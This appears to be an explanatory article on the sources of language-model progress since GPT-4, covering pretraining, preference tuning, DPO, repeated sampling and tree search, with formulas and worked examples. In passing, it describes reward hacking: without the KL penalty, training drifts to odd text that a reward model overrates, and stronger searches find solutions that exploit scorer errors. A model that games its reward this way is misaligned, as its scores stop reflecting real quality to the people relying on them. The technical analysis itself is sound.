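# What Made Frontier Language Models Better after GPT-4: Search, Retrieval, Reinforcement Learning or Something More Fundamental

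## GPT-4, its successors, and the ways a language model can be improved

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It could hold a fluent conversation, write short programs and pass many professional exams. By late 2026 its successors were completing software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day, and settling open problems in mathematics. People often attribute the improvement to tree search, retrieval or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others point to newer kinds of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, or better pretraining, data and network design.

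Two popular explanations for the gains since GPT-4, human feedback and web search, involve techniques that were already in use in 2023. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 described GPT-4 as a transformer that the company had first trained to predict the next token of a document and then tuned on human feedback. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already using GPT-4 and searching the web when the model launched, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing tool within months. Both techniques may have improved since, which could account for some of the gain.

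### From tokens to a base model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Chatbot software generates all of a chatbot's text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

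The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each position, in proportions that depend on the content of both positions. A smaller network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because the stack has a fixed depth, the model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether it is the word "the" or the last digit of a hard sum.

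Pretraining sets the billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, inside this network. They start out random. Developers run the network over a huge body of text and code, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and nudge the parameters so that it predicts a little better. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the quantity they push down is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

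the average surprise per token, known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would reach zero. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. It picks up as much of them as helps to lower $L$.

The result is a base model, which is awkward to talk to because it continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as on an exam sheet. In a late-2026 post about the log-perplexity of its own models (about 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for recent ones), OpenAI described pretraining as the stage that creates a model's capabilities and the later stages as ways to elicit them. This claim is contested, and much of the argument about progress since GPT-4 depends on whether it is true.

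### What comes after pretraining

Post-training covers all training after that first stage. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on examples, in which developers continue next-token training on good answers to sample requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

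Reinforcement learning methods differ most importantly in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. That second model supplies the score. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches a known result or a program passes its tests. A persuasive wrong answer can win a human comparison and still fail a test suite, but many worthwhile tasks have no automatic check.

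A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Asked for 47 × 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. This helps because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens allows more computation on the problem. The intermediate results also stay in the text, where the model can use them in later steps. Users could already get GPT-4 to work this way, and OpenAI says GPT-4's skill at it prompted the company to train for it directly. That led to reasoning models, which developers train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

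Inference compute is the computation spent on answering, as opposed to training. A long chain of thought is one way to spend it. Another is to sample many separate answers. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a model that solves a problem one time in ten would solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. The user still has to recognise the right answer among the ten, and outside of mathematics and programming that can be most of the work.

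Tree search also uses inference compute. A procedure outside the model prompts it for several possible first steps, scores them, continues from the best ones, and backs up when a line of steps fails. This is different from web search, which fetches documents and is what people usually mean by "search" when they talk about chatbots. A reasoning model may also write out an approach, abandon it and start another, which resembles tree search. But the model does this within one long text, without an outside procedure, so the results of experiments on tree search may not apply.

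Web search is a form of retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a prepared store or the web and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. It gives the model access to facts that its training data lacked or that it had learned poorly, but it does not make the model more skilled at using them.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a typical programming scaffold, the model writes a command, and the software executes it and appends the output to the text. The model then reads the output and writes the next command, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the job is done. Without such a loop, a language model cannot run a test or open a file. A published score therefore always depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide on a personal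 blog, lists four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. Its author bets that small changes in each would reorder the top five on most tests.

### How much the models improved

Three measures give an idea of the gain. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one number per model. Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took several of them. It can then place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale, even if easy tests no longer distinguish between the newer models. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

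The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks. METR then runs each model about eight times on every task, inside a scaffold, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

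$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, since $P(h)$ is exactly one half. The number describes the size of the task for a human. It does not describe how long the AI system runs.

FrontierMath, also from Epoch, is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. It did not exist when GPT-4 appeared, so its earliest results are from much later models.

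| Measure | Early value | Late value |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| METR 50% time horizon | about 4 minutes (GPT-4) | about 17 hours (best model as of April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | below 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

In the first row, GPT-4's score comes from Epoch AI's table of models, and the record of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch changed its statistical method between the two, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Globaia, a site that redraws Epoch's data, gives GPT-4 122, the same score Epoch's table gives the June 2023 version. With either score, the gain is about 50 points. The record may already have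 moved again, since Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

Most of those 50 points came from late 2024 on, after the first reasoning models appeared. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty on either score. The top score therefore barely changed between March 2023 and early 2024, and an explanation of progress since GPT-4 has to account mainly for the later period.

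The early time-horizon figure comes from the January revision of METR's tests (METR, 2026), and the late one from Globaia's copy of METR's data. The rise from 4 minutes to 17 hours is roughly eight doublings in three years. But METR treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks, because it contains too few tasks that the newest models fail. The 17-hour figure therefore reflects the limit of the tests more than the model's ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR staff in November 2026, addressed this with a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new round includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities still improve exponentially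 on them.

The FrontierMath scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 88% is on a revised version of the problems, and the earlier score may be on the original ones, so the two are not perfectly comparable. But the revision is unlikely to explain so large a jump, and GPT-5.5 had also reached about 75%. The best score has probably passed 88% by now, since Claude Fable 5 had an index score of 162 and the record has since risen by twelve points.

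All three measures lean towards tasks that a computer can mark. In the same round of METR evaluations, results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of real research tasks that the systems can handle. He mainly objects to extrapolating those horizons into forecasts. He does not dispute that the models improved, and calls their real-world capabilities impressive. The table therefore seems to show a large and real gain in programming and mathematics, and a gain of unknown size in messier work.

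### Four meanings of "fundamental"

People disagree about whether the improvements since GPT-4 came from tricks added to it or from "something more fundamental", but they are often answering different questions.

One architectural question is whether a 2026 model computes differently from a 2023 transformer. A more precise version is whether the gains would disappear if developers kept the new data and training methods but went back to the old network design.

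Another way to improve a model is to change the learning signal, meaning what training treats as success. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, and preference tuning teaches it to give answers that people liked. When answers are checked automatically, success means being correct, even if the model used a method that no person wrote down. GPT-4's training already included reinforcement learning, so anything new here is in the source of the reward.

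A development can also be fundamental because it changes when computation happens. With GPT-4, the vast majority of the computation behind an answer to a hard question happened during training, before the user asked it. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens while working on one problem, so developers can scale up the computation used for each answer as well as the size of the training run.

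The most disputed meaning is that the finished model can do things its base model could not do at all. The alternative is elicitation, in which post-training makes the model do reliably what its base already did occasionally. Pass@k offers a rough test. If the base model solves a problem at least once in a thousand samples, it arguably had the ability already, although a lucky guess among that many samples can look the same. The finished model has to be compared with its own base. A newer base model may well do things that GPT-4's base could not, but that improvement comes from pretraining.

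The first reasoning models show how much the answers to the four questions can differ. A model can write a long chain of thought without a new architecture. The learning signal was new in the relevant sense, and so was the place where the computation went. Whether the training also created new abilities is still disputed. People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to call reasoning models a fundamental advance or a refinement of GPT-4. An experiment usually bears on only one or two of the questions, and a result on one settles little about the others.

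### Why it is hard to divide the credit

The direct way to find out what made a model better would be to remove one ingredient, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. Outsiders cannot do this with frontier models, and they often do not know what the ingredients are. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data and training method, and developers now commonly cite competition as a reason for withholding such details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic, who had access to it, remained unsure how to put it together.

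Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that within the same few months developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. The trend alone cannot show how much each change contributed. Epoch also notes that the speed-up appears in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy to build. This is consistent with reinforcement learning on checkable answers being the cause, but most of the long-running tests are also in those two fields.

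A list of releases has a similar weakness. When a company ships a new model, it has usually changed the base model, the data, the post-training and the scaffold together, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one of them. Descriptions of what improved don't help much in identifying the cause. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, but any of the candidate causes could have produced those improvements.

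Even full disclosure would not settle how much each ingredient contributed, because the ingredients depend on each other. In an invented example, a model scores 20 on a test. Better pretraining alone would raise the score to 30, reinforcement learning alone to 25, and both together to 60. If pretraining is counted first, it gets credit for 10 of the 40 points gained and reinforcement learning for 30. If reinforcement learning is counted first, it gets 5 and pretraining gets 35, and both splits are valid. The real ingredients probably interact in this way, since OpenAI says GPT-4's existing skill with chains of thought made training for them worthwhile.

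The firmest evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. Most of these use smaller or openly available models, but OpenAI tested preference tuning this way on GPT-4 itself. It gave the model exams before and after the tuning, and the average score barely changed.

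## Experiments on preference tuning: what human feedback adds to a fixed model

OpenAI tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A year earlier, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described the method in detail for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3.

### How preference tuning works

Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

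Next they trained a reward model, a network that reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If the reward is 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, the formula gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$ that a person prefers A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to lower $-\log P$ for the choices people made. This loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

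Any two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time, so a reward model can only be a rough guide to what people like.

In the last step, reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

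Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so without the penalty, training can drift towards odd text that happens to get a high score.

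This objective has a known exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with its answers reweighted. If the starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, then with the rewards above and $\beta=1$, the tuned model gives A about 40% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.25$, it gives A 93% of the time.

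The formula doesn't rule out preference tuning creating new abilities. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and the reweighting can increase that probability by a huge factor. With $\beta=0.1$, a one-point advantage in reward would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about one in fifty. In practice, though, reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces, and the model would rarely produce an answer that unlikely.

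Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the two models' probabilities. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

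$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, A has roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%, and B has fallen from 80% to 60%. Putting those ratios into $\sigma$ gives 0.73 again, the preference the reward model would have predicted. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Most of the recent experiments on open models use DPO.

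### InstructGPT and GPT-4, before and after tuning

InstructGPT is the classic evidence for the value of human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond, so prompting alone closed part of the gap.

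Raters probably preferred the small model largely because it did what they had asked, since it's unlikely to have known more than a model over 100 times its size. In one of the examples the researchers picked to illustrate the point, given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. In another, when asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, although it answered the question in about half of its attempts.

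Tuning made GPT-3 worse on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced these models, said the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that tuning could teach the model little because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The small share is weak evidence for this, because a little training can change a model a lot and developers can use more than 2%.

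The GPT-4 comparison measures capability more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists multiple-choice scores on 28 exams for the base model and for the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The prompts for both models included worked examples, which showed the base model what kind of response was expected.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. They fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. The AP Chemistry score rose by 13 points, and the AP Microeconomics score fell by 13. Most of these changes could easily be chance, because some of the exams are short. The drop in microeconomics came from four questions out of 30. On two school mathematics competitions with 25 questions each, the tuned model got one fewer right on the first and three more on the second.

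This is good evidence that RLHF did little for GPT-4's exam knowledge, but the test was narrow. OpenAI left out written answers because a model that follows instructions has an advantage on them, and that advantage is part of what tuning adds. Multiple-choice exams also can't show whether tuning helps with tasks that take hours. And OpenAI had mixed practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks into the pretraining data, so even the base model had learned from more than raw text.

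Tuning did have clear effects elsewhere in the report. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the tuned model was much better. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse. When the base model gave an option a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time, but after post-training the probabilities were much less reliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, though it appears to rely on the GPT-4 report for the basic claim. It also cites newer work which found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user provides it.

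### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested whether a good chatbot needs human feedback at all. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, without preference tuning. On 300 test requests, crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

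From this they argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took the idea further, finding that base and tuned models chose the same most likely next token at most positions in a text, and that a single fixed prompt, with no training, closed much of the quality gap between them.

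The LIMA result's weak point is its reliance on preference ratings of chat answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8k, a test of grade-school mathematics, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers, using the LIMA team's judging prompt. It picked the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings can therefore favor the model that is less often correct, which is also a risk when an AI judge supplies the reward.

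In the same experiments, formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Surface changes were enough to make a base model safe and polite, but it still performed worse than the fully tuned model in mathematics and on TruthfulQA. These results show that post-training can improve reasoning. But the gains in the GSM8k experiment came from fine-tuning on worked examples from the benchmark's own training set, so they provide little evidence about whether human preferences can add ability.

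Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

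the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program includes any examples, prompts or extra parameters needed to adapt the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would need a very long program on their own need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers measured the shortest programs they could find. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt open models to perform strongly on some of the tasks, which covered grade-school mathematics, translation and instruction-following. Reaching the best scores with pretrained models usually took megabytes to gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same scores with post-trained models. Post-training made it easy to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible, which explains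 why both sides of the dispute could find supporting evidence.

However, this measure covers only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The combination of a safe is short but can take a very long time to discover. Low complexity therefore doesn't show that post-training took little work or was unimportant.

### Recent evidence that preference tuning raises scores

Developers have changed where preferences come from since GPT-3, GPT-4 and LIMA, although AI feedback already had a role in 2023. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric during RLHF, mainly to teach the model when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as the crowd workers agreed with each other (82%). *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which presents a Russian reasoning model, describes a more automated method. Its developers sampled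 16 answers to each request from the model itself, scored them, and used the best and worst as a training pair. They report better reasoning structure, among other gains.

Some comparisons on open models find that preference tuning raises benchmark scores. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been fine-tuned on different datasets. Scores rose on all the reasoning tests, on TruthfulQA and especially on instruction-following, and the average across one public leaderboard's tests rose by roughly two points. For the version fine-tuned on the Tulu dataset, the score on the harder mathematics test rose significantly, while the GSM8k score fell a little. Coding scores also fell slightly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that even weak preference data can produce strong gains, which would mean that the benefit does not depend on copying a much better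 teacher.

A higher score may still come from more reliable use of an existing ability. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) tested this on logic problems whose solutions a program can check. Its smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 7,213 problems at least once both with DPO and with fine-tuning alone. It solved another 25 only with DPO, and eight only with fine-tuning alone. At 27 billion parameters, DPO added seven problems and lost none. DPO most clearly improved how consistently the models solved a problem over repeated attempts. But the set seems to have contained only about 7,250 problems, so fine-tuning alone had left almost none unsolved on which DPO could show a new ability.

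*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used preference tuning to repair damage from earlier training. Fine-tuning had caused the project's 8-billion-parameter model to skip its reasoning in 64.5% of its answers. DPO got it to reason again and recovered part of the lost benchmark performance. Comparing the model only before and after DPO would suggest that preference tuning had added capability, although the model was only regaining something it had lost.

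Reliability matters a great deal for long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Preference tuning could therefore have let models finish longer tasks without teaching them any new kind of step. None of these experiments tested this possibility, and the recent ones used models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they may miss effects in frontier models.

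### Was instruction-following a precondition for later gains?

Preference tuning made models much more usable and raised their ratings, but tests on fixed models suggest it contributed little to solving harder problems. The later gains may still have depended on it. An agent's scaffold needs the model to issue commands in an agreed format, which a model can't do if it responds to a request with more requests, as GPT-3 did with the frog story. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers likewise needs attempts in which the checker can find an answer.

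*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) supports part of this reply. In experiments on a base model with 1 billion parameters, a small amount of fine-tuning that taught only the form of a worked answer was enough for reinforcement learning to then improve the reasoning. But that fine-tuning used examples and no human preferences, and LIMA also learned to follow instructions from examples alone. The reply is therefore a good argument that instruction-following matters, but a weaker one that human feedback does. GPT-4 could also follow instructions in 2023, so instruction-following can help explain the improvement in later models only if long tasks required them to follow instructions much more reliably than GPT-4 did.

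## Experiments on tree search and repeated sampling

Tree search and repeated sampling have a model write more text for each problem but, unlike preference tuning, don't change its parameters. Researchers can therefore measure their effect fairly easily by running the same model with and without them.

### From majority voting to Monte Carlo tree search

The simplest method is a majority vote. The software samples, say, 100 chains of thought for one question and returns the most common final answer. This works when correct chains agree and mistaken ones give many different answers, but fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. It is of little use for essays or programs, because two good outputs rarely match word for word.

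Best-of-n replaces the vote with a scorer, usually a network trained to predict whether an answer is correct. A good scorer can pick out a right answer that came up only once. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined scoring and voting by adding the scores of all samples that share a final answer. If three samples give 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one sample gives 15 with a score of 0.9, 12 wins by 1.3 to 0.9.

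Beam search also scores unfinished solutions. It needs a step-level reward model (also called a process reward model), which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end up correct. Snell and colleagues' version samples $N$ possible first steps, keeps the best $N/M$, and samples $M$ continuations of each. With $N=16$ and $M=4$, it keeps four first steps and samples four second steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete or it has gone through 40 rounds.

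Once beam search drops a line of reasoning, it never returns to it. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to choose its moves in the board game Go, can return to any line. For every step it has tried, it records the number of visits and the average result. In the standard version, the procedure starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves from a position $s$ to the next step $a$ with the highest value of

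$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result after taking step $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits that continued with $a$. The second term is large for steps the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight.

Suppose $c=0.5$ and the search has visited a position ten times. Step A has eight visits and an average result of 0.6, and step B has two visits and an average of 0.4. The formula gives A 0.87 and B 0.94, so the search picks B, even though its average is lower. The model then writes a new step after B, and a scorer estimates the chance of success from there. If the estimate is 0.1, B's average falls to 0.3 over three visits and its value to 0.75, so the search picks A next. If the estimate is 0.9, B's value rises to 1.01 and the search picks B again.

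### What repeated sampling adds

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries will solve it at least once in 100 independent tries about 87% of the time, since $1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$. But on average only two of the 100 answers will be correct. A test suite can find the correct answers, but a majority vote will usually miss them if some wrong answer comes up more often.

Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass@k from a larger set of $N$ samples. If $C$ of those are correct, the estimate for one problem is

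$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@5 comes to 78%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how the share of problems solved changes with repeated attempts, up to 10,000 per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold, at less than a third of the cost. The 56% counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests, but a programmer facing a new bug often has no test that can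 tell which attempt is right.

Without an automatic way to check answers, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappears. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model picked the final answer, accuracy over the same range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best, because these methods missed almost all of the extra correct answers.

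Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, since many answers on MATH are short numbers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Guessing is much less likely to produce a working program, and sampling only helps if the model has some chance of success. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 tries, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data.

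### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, May 2023) reported the best-known test of tree search on GPT-4. The test used the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

Their software asked GPT-4 to propose first equations and then to rate each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. It collected three ratings for each candidate, kept the best five, and repeated the process for the second and third equations. They ran it on 100 fairly hard games.

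| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved | Used the true result to select or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | No |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% | No |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% | No |
| Tree search, keeping 1 candidate per step | 45% | No |
| Tree search, keeping 5 candidates per step | 74% | No |
| Direct answer with up to 10 corrections | 27% | Yes |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Yes |
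| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | Yes |

The important comparison is with the best of 100 chains. Even with a perfect judge choosing among them, the chains solved far fewer games than tree search did, so tree search did more than add extra attempts. About 60% of single chains had already made the game unwinnable with their first equation, but GPT-4 still continued them to the end. Tree search could drop such a start after one step.

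The search took many model calls, though. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the number at roughly 280 per game, with about 70 nodes and four calls for each. The task also suited the method unusually well. A solution has exactly three steps, and it's easy to see that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. Yao and colleagues purposely chose problems that call for planning or search. A half-finished proof or half-written program is much harder to judge, and the result doesn't show that tree search would have helped GPT-4 with proofs or programming.

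### Search in place of a larger model

Snell and colleagues tested the methods on a less convenient task, the MATH benchmark, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained a step-level reward model on OpenAI's published human judgments of reasoning steps, but even best-of-n could select wrong solutions that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. They then had PaLM 2 complete solutions many times from each intermediate step, and trained the reward model to predict how often those completions were correct.

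With a small budget, beam search clearly beat best-of-n, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search simulates several steps ahead before scoring, and the researchers consider it representative of Monte Carlo tree search at answer time. It generally did worst for the same amount of computation. The likely cause is that a more powerful search finds more solutions that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long.

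The results depended heavily on problem difficulty. The researchers divided the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. More beam search made results worse on the two easiest levels, but beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the third and fourth. No method helped much on the hardest level. Choosing the best method for each level nearly matched or slightly beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, but this figure left out the considerable computation needed to find out how hard each problem was.

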